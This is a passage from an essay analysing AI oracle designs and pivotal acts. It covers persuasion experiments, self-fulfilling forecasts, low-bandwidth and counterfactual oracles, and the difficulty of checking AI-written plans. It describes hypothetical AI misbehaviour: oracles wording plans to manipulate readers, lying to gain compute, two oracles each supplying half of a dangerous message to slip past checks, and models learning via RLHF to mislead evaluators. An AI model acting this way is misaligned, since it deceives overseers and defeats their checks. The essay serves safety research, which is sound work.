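4. It asks for observations as they arrive and gives one step at a time, which people by default will not understand.

In the first two cases, Soares wrote, the oracle is about as useful as a rock. In the third, the operators have to make sure that the new reasoner is safe, which is the problem they hoped the oracle would spare them. The fourth case is like that of the beginner with the chess engine. Soares thought that calling such a system an "oracle" only reassured people who should be worried.

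Soares doubted that the oracle would design a simple reasoner whose goals people can inspect, because specifying any working mind is hard and specifying a transparent one is apparently harder. An AI that understands minds that well probably arrives later than cruder AIs that are already dangerous, so he asked why those had not ended the world five years earlier. One commenter imagined a world that survives because alignment is only slightly too hard for a small group of people, and a crude AI solves it while still too weak to gain much power against opponents. The commenter found this less convincing after writing it down.

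Soares's third case is less bad if the reasoner is a person. Ordinary plans deal with branching by leaving decisions to people. For example, a campaign plan can leave its lawyers to answer whatever objections the other side raises, without listing them. An oracle could write that kind of plan in a few pages, but it would work only as well as the people carrying it out, so their judgement would have to be good enough at every branch. Soares allowed that a complete plan might cure cancer through an enormous amount of fast trial and error, but he knew of no pivotal act that looked so easy.

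### How much power fits into a short answer

A commenter on Soares's argument doubted that useful plans have to branch so much. A good chess coach could probably write instructions for beating this commenter at least once. An oracle might do the same against a particular expert by exploiting unnoticed habits in that expert's play. A casual player replied that beginners cannot calculate far enough to apply such advice, and that the best the oracle could offer is a list of trick openings. Others imagined a book of a hundred new concepts, each as useful as "development" or "pressure", explained so well that readers would remember them immediately.

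One participant estimated how often a memorised line of moves would work. If each of the opponent's replies is 98% predictable, a line of 40 moves works with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. A line of ten moves works about 82% of the time, but ten moves rarely finish a game. The estimate also assumes that the opponent suspects nothing. A champion who guesses that the beginner is reciting a script can play a few odd moves that the script doesn't cover.

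Outside chess, short answers can be extremely powerful. The sequence of an mRNA vaccine is a few thousand letters long and protects people on every continent, because human cells everywhere translate it the same way and don't adapt their strategy as a chess opponent would.

The objection therefore succeeds where the thing acted on is predictable. Rival AI projects are more like the champion, since they will change their behaviour once they learn what is happening. A short plan against them can still work if it is kept secret from them, or if it is so fast and forceful that their responses make no difference. But secrecy, speed and force also make a plan hard to check and to stop. Operators who insist on a complete plan of a few pages may therefore push the search towards the worst plans, unless they rule those features out.

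### Ngo's list and the Riemann hypothesis

Operators who want to make the weakest request that is still strong enough need to know where danger begins. To find that point, Ngo listed tasks ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, and asked how agentic the first AI able to do each one would be. He hoped that for at least one pivotal task the answer would be "not very". He was not concerned with what an arbitrarily powerful system would do with the same task, since everyone agreed that it would be dangerous.

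The commenters tried to draw the line at founding a billion-dollar company. One thought that a special-purpose program might do this safely by trading shares very well. But if the company also had to sell a real product in an established, competitive industry, the commenter expected that only a dangerous AI could succeed, because outwitting competitors is a short step from outwitting people in general. The wording of a request can also make it dangerous even when the intended task is not. Another commenter pointed out that an easier way to meet the target would be to build a modest software company, then destabilise the government and cause hyperinflation, which would make a billion dollars easy to reach.

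A third commenter judged safety by what people can verify, and considered chess and theorem proving safe because anyone can confirm that the output consists only of chess moves or proof steps. For other problems, the commenter wanted an environment small enough for people to state their goal completely, and an AI that cannot work out that a larger world exists.

The list dates from the discussion that followed the 2021 conversation, and machines have since moved further along it. Its third task was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how closely a standard formula predicts the number of primes. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof on November 20, 2026, found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines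 of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and talks to people. In August, an unreleased version had already improved a lower bound in work on the same problem. Anthropic says this began when an employee who was not a mathematician told the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself and left the mathematical choices to it. Claude began by trying 650 ideas and produced 31 million tokens over two sessions.

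The full proof needed more human direction. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of repeated work guided by an expert. Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem, then moved the search to a setting where he could apparently combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

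Ngo had guessed that the argument for danger fails for this task, and the guess now looks right. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is given the Riemann hypothesis as its task and converts the solar system into computing hardware to work on it. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis without doing anything like that, even though a general language model has information about the larger world. The third commenter's last condition was therefore unnecessary, at least in this case.

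Ngo had also written that humans took over the world before they solved the hypothesis because human intelligence, though general, is geared more towards building civilisations than towards mathematics. He hoped that AI would have the opposite bias, and AI has now solved the hypothesis without taking over the world. Another commenter had warned that such an order may only reflect what everyone was trying to do. AI companies worked hard on famous theorems and did not ask their models to take over the world.

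Yudkowsky saw the result as a warning. Williams quotes him calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and comparing the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. An argument he made in 2021 helps explain his alarm. He said that training a system to drive red cars superbly also gives it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones, and he expected deep mathematical skill to carry over to other goals in much the same way. Williams also gives the opposite view, that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

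We can't use the proof to decide between them, because its success didn't depend on how anyone would react. Lean accepts a correct argument even if people object to it. A plan to stop rival projects has to survive resistance from governments and companies, and no program can verify that it works before people try it. An expert also guided the search for months, so the result is weak evidence of what a machine would do if given the goal and left alone.

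Williams reports that skilled forecasters had put the chance of AI solving another problem of this rank by the end of the year at 10%, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of this one would come around 2050. If experts misjudge by decades when a machine will manage a well-defined task in their own field, operators should not expect to be able to place a request just below Ngo's threshold, the level at which an oracle becomes dangerous.

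### A pivotal act made only of proof

Yudkowsky conceded a lot about the form of an answer when he took an interest in a pivotal act that needs only a proof. He thought finding such an act would immediately outrank every other line of research, provided nobody had to explain the theorem to people. He said it would still not be safe, and that he did not know how to build the prover without killing everybody. The shallow machine he had in mind would learn a vast number of proof patterns by practising against itself and then search very deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as humans do.

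The concession only partly covers the Riemann proof. The answer had the safe form, but it came from Claude, a general system that could have been asked for other things. Even the form carried some risk, because Lean files are programs that run on a computer. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Formal proofs appeal to operators because a checker can replace trust in the oracle. Nobody yet understands the proof's 17 million lines, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, but mathematicians can still rely on the theorem because a checker can verify the proof. If nobody understood a plan for stopping rival projects, operators would have no such check on it.

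Yudkowsky thought requests quickly lose this advantage as they move from mathematics to science. A scientific AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. It usually also has to design experiments, which means searching for actions with particular effects, and people then have to understand and judge its results. He accepted one intermediate case, an AI that studies data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. This would be meaningfully less dangerous than an AI that designs a nanomachine, but he could not see a pivotal act for which it would be enough.

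Ngo suggested something closer to a proof. The oracle could supply arguments, demonstrations or proofs about the risk from AI that are convincing enough to frighten the most important decision-makers into slowing down. A proof would rest on assumptions about real AI systems, and officials who disliked the conclusion would dispute those assumptions. If the operators then asked for whatever argument would persuade the officials, they would again be requesting an answer chosen for its effect on people.

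Mathematics is not always isolated from the world, either. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that online encryption depends on the difficulty of splitting large numbers into their prime factors. In late November 2026, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a fast way to do this. The company had actually found an algorithm against a little-used form of encryption, and running it would take a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. If the rumours had been true, a purely mathematical answer would have exposed banks and governments everywhere. Operators who request only proofs therefore still have to consider what each theorem would let people do, and nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop a rival laboratory.

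### Many smaller acts by many institutions

All four requests so far assume that one group sets out to stop everyone else. The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak act would be enough, but rejects the idea that a single group should carry out a strong one. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposes that many institutions could bring about the same outcome together.

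Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters (devices that disable electronics) shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. Critch assumes for the sake of argument that this would be enough. The system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it.

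Critch's reasons are mostly about how people behave. A laboratory that intends to burn everyone else's GPUs will frighten its rivals, who will race to get their own decisive system first. It also has to hire people who are willing to violate property laws and national borders, and its chief executive may wonder when they will do the same to their employer. A process with many steps changes the world gradually and alarms people less. Critch does not predict that humanity will manage the necessary coordination.

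Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had spoken of burning all GPUs in order to be frank about how scary such things are. Other commenters said that software for recognising rogue AI would be complex and need constant updates, so a superhuman hacker could probably break into it. One thought that the emitters would in practice be warheads, so a false alarm could mean firing a missile into another country.

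These replies are a serious problem for the immune system, but a pivotal process could aim at something else. Dividing the goal also looks like a promising way for the operators to ask for weaker answers. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one plan in a trillion is a complete solution, which is 40 bits, and that the solution splits into four independent parts of ten bits each. Each part then needs a search through only about 1,000 candidates. If one candidate in a million is ruthless, the four searches together have about a 0.4% chance of finding a ruthless one, while a search through a trillion would almost certainly find one.

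The saving disappears if the parts have to fit together. When the right emitter depends on the detector, and both depend on which governments agree, someone has to judge whole combinations, of which there are a trillion. Yudkowsky made a related point to Ngo. Asking for one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would be asking for nearly as much as a hundred million, because almost all the difficulty is in making the first.

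Splitting a question into smaller ones does not weaken the overall answer if they all still serve one goal. A user who extracts a program from a yes-or-no oracle one bit at a time still ends up with the complete program. Similarly, if twelve ministries each ask for one chapter of the same plan, the plan is as strong as if one ministry had asked for all of it. The answers are weaker only if each institution has a goal that makes sense by itself and can judge its own result without knowing what the others are doing.

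Some of the work can be divided like this. A bank can ask for help securing its own software, and a chip company can ask how to record where its products go. Neither needs an oracle that understands world politics, and each can stop if the advice turns out badly. Persuading or forcing the last unwilling country to accept inspections can't be divided, and it may be nearly all of the difficulty. If so, a process would leave the operators with a smaller problem that is no easier to solve. It would also take time, and Yudkowsky estimates that the operators have two years at most.

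## Deciding whether to read the answer

After the oracle produces an answer, the operators can still delete it unread. If they read the plan, reject it and destroy every copy, any harm that results comes from reading it. Harm from following the plan occurs only if somebody carries out its steps, so the operators can avoid it by refusing, provided that reading the plan has not damaged their judgement.

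Reading the answer could be dangerous even if it only slightly weakens the operators' judgement, without putting them under the oracle's control. If clear-headed operators would reject 95% of disastrous plans, and a well-written answer lowered this to 80% (both figures are invented), the share they accept would rise fourfold, from 5% to 20%.

Reading the answer can do harm even without manipulation. A forecast can come true because people believe it, and some knowledge is dangerous for anyone to have.

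### Text that works on its readers

Yudkowsky worries that the output of Ngo's hypothetical planner might corrupt real readers as well as imagined ones. This is plausible because both share a human psychology. If the imagined plan works best when nobody asks follow-up questions, the search may favour wording that discourages them, and this wording will have much the same effect on real readers.

A planning oracle that assumes its plan will be followed has less reason to word it so as to persuade the operators. But a plan for stopping rival AI projects may need persuasive text anyway, such as a speech to a rival company's board. A search would select the speech for its effect on intelligent, suspicious people. The operators have to read the speech to check it, and it could affect them in the same way.

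Nobody can measure how persuasive a superhuman oracle would be, but researchers have measured how persuasive today's language models are. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with a total sample of 76,977. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. These are relative gains, so a 51% increase would turn a 10-point shift in opinion into a shift of about 15 points. Both methods had larger effects than using a larger model or tailoring the message to the individual, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

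This is mildly good news for the operators, since an oracle that nobody has trained or told to persuade should be less persuasive than one built for it. But the models in these experiments were not competing against skilled humans. Earlier work, including *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* by Salvi and colleagues (2025), suggested that some chatbots could match or beat ordinary online workers at persuasion.

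*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The table shows how many points the ratings shifted, relative to those of people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

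| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI therefore moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Even after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, the debaters trailed it by 4.1 points.

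The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to roughly 50 words per message and 90 seconds per reply, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied.

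In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could detect no effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

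These experiments measured average shifts in opinion among paid volunteers, who had at most a pound at stake. Critics of oracles worry about a much stronger effect, that a text could get a particular reader to do a particular thing they had resolved not to do. The experiments don't show that any AI can do this, or that one will soon be able to.

It is hard to say whether operators would be easier or harder to persuade than the volunteers. They would be on guard and could consult colleagues, and a written plan cannot answer their objections as a chatbot can. The AI's lead over humans was also somewhat smaller among people who knew the issue well. But nobody would know much about the subject of a superhuman plan, and the oracle would be far more capable than the models in these experiments. Being on guard may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages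 as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Even persuasion only as strong as what was measured could tip a divided committee. The operators can reduce this risk by asking for short answers and taking days over each one. But the limits on length and speed only brought the AI down to the level of very good human debaters, who are still persuasive. A long plan full of technical claims is also the kind of text that gives an AI its advantage.

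### Two contrary forecasts that both come true

An oracle can change events without manipulating anybody. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of an election in which voters trust an AI so much that they vote for whoever it predicts will win.

Suppose that in an election with 100 voters, forty will always vote for Alice, forty will always vote for Bob, and twenty will vote for whichever candidate the oracle predicts will win. The candidate it names will win by 60 votes to 40, so either forecast would be correct. Accuracy therefore gives the oracle no reason to choose one forecast over the other, and something else must determine its choice, perhaps an accident of training or a hidden preference. Even a perfect forecasting record would not reveal which it was.

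The danger is greater if training rewards the oracle for predicting the future correctly. Bengio pointed out that such an oracle could gain by lying now to get more computing power later, or by making the world simpler to predict. Killing everyone would do the latter, because a world without living people is very easy to predict. Consequence invariance is meant to remove this incentive from his predictor.

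A plan for stopping rival projects would contain many forecasts that people might act on. Suppose one forecast is that a foreign government will break an agreement on AI in March. The operators reject the plan but believe the forecast, and they persuade their own government to break the agreement in February. The foreign government then does the same in March. The forecast was correct, even though nobody followed any of the plan.

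*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that warnings should ideally be self-negating, meaning that people act on them and prevent what was predicted. If an oracle warns that a dam will burst and engineers repair it, the forecast turns out false because the warning worked. An oracle that aims only to be right has no reason to give that warning, at least if it expects the engineers to listen.

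### Knowledge that nobody can unlearn

The third kind of harm comes from dangerous information in the plan, which operators who read it will still know even if they reject the plan. This harm requires neither manipulation nor a mistake. Bengio and colleagues list bioweapon design, improved explosives and propaganda for manipulating whole populations among the things a user could get from Scientist AI. A plan for stopping rival projects could contain any of these. It might also have to describe how to build the dangerous AI, so that inspectors know what to look for.

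The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each reader independently has a 1% chance per year of leaking the dangerous part (an invented figure), the chance of a leak within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, with five readers and about 18% with twenty. But a smaller group is less likely to notice what is wrong with the plan.

Making the oracle more honest does not help here, because a false recipe for a weapon is less dangerous than a true one. Bengio's guardrail could withhold a dangerous answer before anybody reads it. People can also avoid asking for some details.

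### What fits into ten bits

The simplest precaution against manipulation is to have people draw up a list of answers they consider safe and allow the oracle only to pick one. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a low-bandwidth oracle. An oracle limited to ten bits can choose among 2¹⁰, or 1,024, answers. Because it can only give a number, it has no way to flatter or argue.

The oracle also can't write a plan in ten bits. The 5,000-character plan in the earlier example takes 40,000 bits, and ten bits are only enough for its first letter. The oracle could only pick from plans that people have already written.

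Asking for a longer answer in several parts is dangerous again, even if each part is short enough to be safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider operators who trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, so the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. This is safe only if people can verify the first half before they ask for the second, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that for a plan whose steps only make sense together. A single oracle must also care only about its current answer, or it could spread a harmful message over many replies.

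Short answers do not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts either, since an oracle needs only one bit to name the winner of a two-way election. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. They say the worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. "Which of these plans will succeed?" may be such a question, because a trusted oracle's endorsement could bring a plan the money and allies it needs.

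Ten bits can also carry dangerous knowledge if the reader already has most of it. Someone with a list of 1,024 modified viruses needs only ten bits to learn which is the deadliest.

### Scoring the oracle only when nobody reads

The other design in the same paper, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. After the oracle answers, a random device occasionally triggers an "erasure", which means nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system later scores the oracle on how closely its answer matched what actually happened. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before reading the answer.

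The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when it has no readers, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. It still has a reason to be accurate, because it cannot know in advance which answers the device will erase. Let F be the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and o the oracle's answer. If the score is −(F − o)² and the chance of erasure is p, the expected reward is

−p × [variance of F + (m − o)²],

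where m is the average value of F, and the variance is its spread, when nobody reads the answer. The oracle can only affect the last term, which is smallest when o = m. Its best answer is thus an honest forecast for a world in which nobody hears the forecast.

This also partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about hypothetical worlds. The hypothetical world here contains no readers, so the oracle has nobody to corrupt. The protection works only if training produced an oracle that cares only about this reward, and Yudkowsky doubted that developers could ensure this. The automated scoring system also has to be safe from tampering.

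The operators have to accept forecasts for a world slightly different from their own, one in which nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 with the forecast unread, the oracle correctly forecasts 6 for that case. But when people read the forecast, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. During training, the network's error fell to zero for the erased answers but not for those that people read.

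Such errors are often tolerable, and for warnings they are what people want. In the dam example, a counterfactual oracle would forecast the disaster that happens if nobody reads the warning. But if the answer is actually erased, the warning is lost. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that avoids this, in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses to work out its answer.

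The original design has a worse problem with plans, because somebody has to be able to score the answer after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if people test the treatment even when they haven't seen the answer. If the device erases a plan the oracle wrote, nobody can follow it, so there is no result to score. People could write the plan themselves and ask whether it will work, but they would have to commit to carrying it out even if the device erased the answer, without the forecast that was supposed to tell them whether the plan was safe.

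A counterfactual oracle is therefore poorly suited to writing a pivotal plan. It could still forecast facts that would help people write one, such as how many chips a rival will install by June. The operators must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would predict that they will read the second one's answer, so its forecast would no longer describe a world in which nobody reads an answer.

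### Forecasting the effect of the forecast

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed something similar for Scientist AI, which could make its predictions for a simulated world where it does not exist or has no effect. The 2026 paper on the predictor takes the opposite approach. Bengio now wants each forecast to take account of its own publication. For a statement y and a background x, a forecast q should satisfy

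q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability and "do" means that somebody actually publishes q. In words, the predictor should still agree with its forecast after allowing for the effect of releasing it. The same idea gives a better answer for the company that would have made 6. A forecast of 10.5 leads to a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, so it is correct even though people read it.

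The company has only one such forecast, but an election can have several. Suppose that Alice wins 95% of the time if the published probability of her winning is above 60%, 5% of the time if it is below 40%, and half the time if it is in between. Forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% are then all consistent. If voters prefer an underdog, there may be no consistent forecast, because publishing any forecast makes it wrong. This happens if Alice wins 90% of the time when the forecast gives her a chance of 50% or less, and 10% of the time when it gives her more.

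The scaffold, not the predictor, chooses among the consistent forecasts. It is the ordinary software that passes questions to the predictor and selects which answers to release. Bengio requires it to follow explicit, auditable rules, such as choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. In the underdog election, that is 50%, which is 40 points too low because Alice wins 90% of the time when that forecast is released.

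This prevents the predictor from steering events through a hidden choice between forecasts, and it makes the forecasts more accurate for people who will act on them. But the rule still influences the future. In the first election, a scaffold that chooses between 5% and 95% practically chooses the winner, so whoever wrote its rule has more power than any voter. Withholding the forecast would be better, and Bengio and colleagues suggest a guardrail that does this when a prediction would sway an election.

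The method also requires the operators to say who will read the forecast. A forecast that accounts for the reactions of five people who read it in private may be wrong once a newspaper prints it. For example, rivals who learn that a plan has a 90% chance of stopping them will try to lower that chance.

A forecast given as a probability rounded to the nearest percent leaves very little room for persuasion, because it has only 101 possible values (less than seven bits). But the predictor then has to judge plans from another source. If a language model writes the plans and a search selects the ones people are most likely to approve, the selected plans can be persuasively worded even if the predictor reports every probability honestly.

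### Reading a sincere plan

If an oracle does not aim to manipulate its readers, and nobody selects its answers for their effect on readers, the risk of manipulation is small. The answer could still contain self-fulfilling forecasts or dangerous knowledge, but the operators can limit both risks by controlling who reads it and what it may contain. Reading it may then be no riskier than reading other secret documents about weapons or foreign governments.

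Following the plan is still dangerous even if the oracle is sincere, just as a drug with undiscovered side effects can harm a patient whose doctor is honest. In the earlier invented example, a sincere oracle removes the 30% risk from an AI's own aims, but the 20% risk from the plan's steps remains until somebody finds out what is wrong with them, and the operators have to read the steps to do that.

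## Checking the plan without the oracle's help

Operators who have read the plan can study it, show it to experts, test parts of it or run it past other AI systems. They shouldn't rely on the oracle's own assurances, because anything that corrupted the plan may have corrupted them too. It is unclear whether these checks can distinguish a good plan from a fatal one.

### Yudkowsky's case against checking

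Yudkowsky thinks people can't check the plan without the oracle's help. "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, includes two points about checking.

Point 29 is that an AI's outputs have their effects only after passing through the world, which people only partly understand, so people can't tell from an output whether its effects will be good. Elsewhere in the list he imagines showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They wouldn't know why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physics they haven't discovered.

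They could at least build the machine, switch it on and feel the cold, but they would learn about only one of its effects. From about 1930, manufacturers filled refrigerators and air conditioners with chlorofluorocarbons, gases that don't burn or poison people when they leak. The engineers understood these machines very well, but it took until 1974 for two chemists to work out that the gases drift up to the stratosphere and can destroy the ozone layer.

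Yudkowsky argues in point 30 that the problem should be worst for a pivotal act. If people can't stop rival projects today, a plan that does so must use something the AI has worked out and they haven't, even if it is only that this sequence of actions leads to this result. People who didn't know that can't use their own knowledge to work out everything else the sequence will do. If they could foresee every effect of an AI's plans, he argues, the AI would be much weaker than humans in that domain. He concludes that no pivotal output is "humanly checkable" in a way that would make it safe to use.

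People can often check answers they couldn't have found themselves. Few people can say offhand which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to make 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 do. An oracle's plan might likewise combine facts that experts can confirm one by one but had never thought to put together.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when it concerns safety. The operators can confirm that a plan will work by following one chain of events from the first step to the goal. Confirming that it is safe is harder, because they have to rule out every chain that ends in disaster, including those nobody has thought of. The refrigerator engineers made sure that their design worked but missed the harm it would cause.

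### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback, answered the list in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called the claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his view, it doesn't match experience in research and development, where checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field.

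Christiano thinks the whole idea of a pivotal act, such as secretly melting the world's GPUs, is misguided. He expects AI to reduce the danger through many contributions, such as better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of risk. Those are easier to check than a plan for stopping every rival at once.

Christiano gave a reader several examples of work that is easier to check than to produce. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. Physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics explains their experiments far more easily than they could have invented it. A buyer can test a chip that only a few companies in the world could build. He thought philosophy and alignment ideas are also easier to check than to produce, though he admitted that the evidence there is less objective.

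Others in the discussion weren't convinced. One pointed out that much of expertise is knowing what to ask. A client may check that a program works but never ask whether anyone else will be able to modify it. Another said that a plan's author might try to fool its reviewers, a problem physicists don't face when they study nature. Christiano answered that building a fake chip that passes careful inspection is probably much harder than building a good one, and that recognising a sound argument against the fake is easier still.

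A third commenter agreed that checking a plan is much easier than inventing one but doubted that it is easy enough for the operators. If inventing a plan took a thousand times the ability of the best human strategist and checking it took ten times, Christiano would be right that checking is easier, but the operators still couldn't check the plan.

Wentworth, who argued that most effective plans are hostile, thinks a great deal depends on this disagreement. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano considers checking solutions "easy" in some general sense. If Wentworth adopted that one belief and followed its implications, most of Wentworth's other views about AI would resemble Christiano's.

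### A proof, a program, a drug and a political strategy

How far Christiano's rule holds depends on what people are checking.

Checking without the oracle's help works best for proofs, though human readers make mistakes with them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the error. Checking proofs with a program like Lean largely prevents such mistakes, which is why mathematicians accept the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis although nobody yet understands it.

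People still have to read the statement being proved, because a mistaken definition could turn the Riemann hypothesis into a much easier problem with the same name. But the statement and its definitions are tiny compared with the proof, and experts already understood them. They could therefore state exactly what they wanted and have a machine check whether the proof established it, and they would have lost only time if it had failed.

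Software is harder to check because many defects, unlike a crash, give no sign that something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the hidden checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Operators should therefore give little weight to how sure their reviewers feel.

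Writing software can be easier than checking it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. Programmers can keep to simple constructions, but reviewers have to check whatever they are given. Reviewers can avoid much of this trouble by refusing code that is hard to read. They can also demand a formal proof that the program meets an exact specification. But writing the specification is often about as much work as writing the program, and it only protects against the problems its author remembered to include.

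Regulators judge drugs mostly by trials, so they can approve some drugs that work in ways nobody fully understands. Doctors give a drug to a few volunteers, then to hundreds of patients and then to thousands, so they can stop after the first bad reactions, when only a few people have been harmed. But trials miss rare harms. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. The chance of at least one such death in a trial with 3,000 patients is only 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%.

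A political strategy can't be verified like a mathematical proof or tested on patients like a drug. For example, a plan might require the operators to get three governments to sign a secret agreement, then publish evidence about the rival laboratories on a set day. Lawyers can check whether the ministers have the power to sign, and engineers can check whether the evidence is genuine, but nobody can check how a fourth government will respond, because its leaders haven't decided yet. Simulating the crisis can help, but the simulation will include only the reactions that its designers, or the AI models playing the governments, come up with.

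Checking the plan is an example of what Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Such a task has no clear standard of success, and human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Science is full of these tasks, and scientists have often judged badly. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travels through an invisible "aether". Physics recovered because experiments are repeatable and somebody eventually did the right one. Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment research has no safe way to learn from its mistakes, since an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone notices the error. Operators who follow a plan for stopping every rival also have no safe way to learn from a mistake.

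Checking a plan the way Lean checks a mathematical proof would require an exact statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and rules that determine what follows from each step. Nobody has such a statement, because no one can list everything that must not go wrong. Mathematicians can choose their axioms, but rules for predicting governments and markets would be a model of the world, which may be mistaken. A machine-checked proof based on that model would show that the plan is safe in reality only to the extent that the model is accurate.

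So Christiano's rule gets weaker along this series, and most of a plan to stop rival AI projects, though probably not all, falls near the end where the rule is weakest. If most of a plan consisted of proofs, software and equipment that people can test on a small scale, careful reviewers could check much of it, and the rest might be short enough to debate thoroughly.

### Plans that win because reviewers like them

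Checking becomes much less reliable once the reviewers' approval influences which plans they see. A reviewer's rating reflects how good a plan is, plus some error. If the operators collect thousands of plans and keep the one with the highest rating, they will tend to get one that the reviewers greatly overrated, even without any deceit. Similarly, when companies bid for an oil field of unknown size, the winner tends to be the one that overestimated it the most.

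An experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) shows how misleading a trained checker can be. In each trial, a checker scored N candidate answers and the highest-scoring one was picked. When the checker actually ran the candidates, the true score kept rising as N grew, reaching 0.83. When the checker was a model trained to guess which candidates were correct, the true score peaked at around N = 512 and fell to 0.10 by N = 2,048, even though the model's ratings kept rising.

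Human reviewers are more like the trained model, because they judge by features that usually accompany success. Training an AI on their judgements could therefore teach it to look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually involves training one model to imitate people's ratings, then training another to get high ratings from the first.

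Wen and colleagues applied this to small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program and was rewarded for passing two very simple tests, because people in pilot studies had mostly checked programs with simple tests. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

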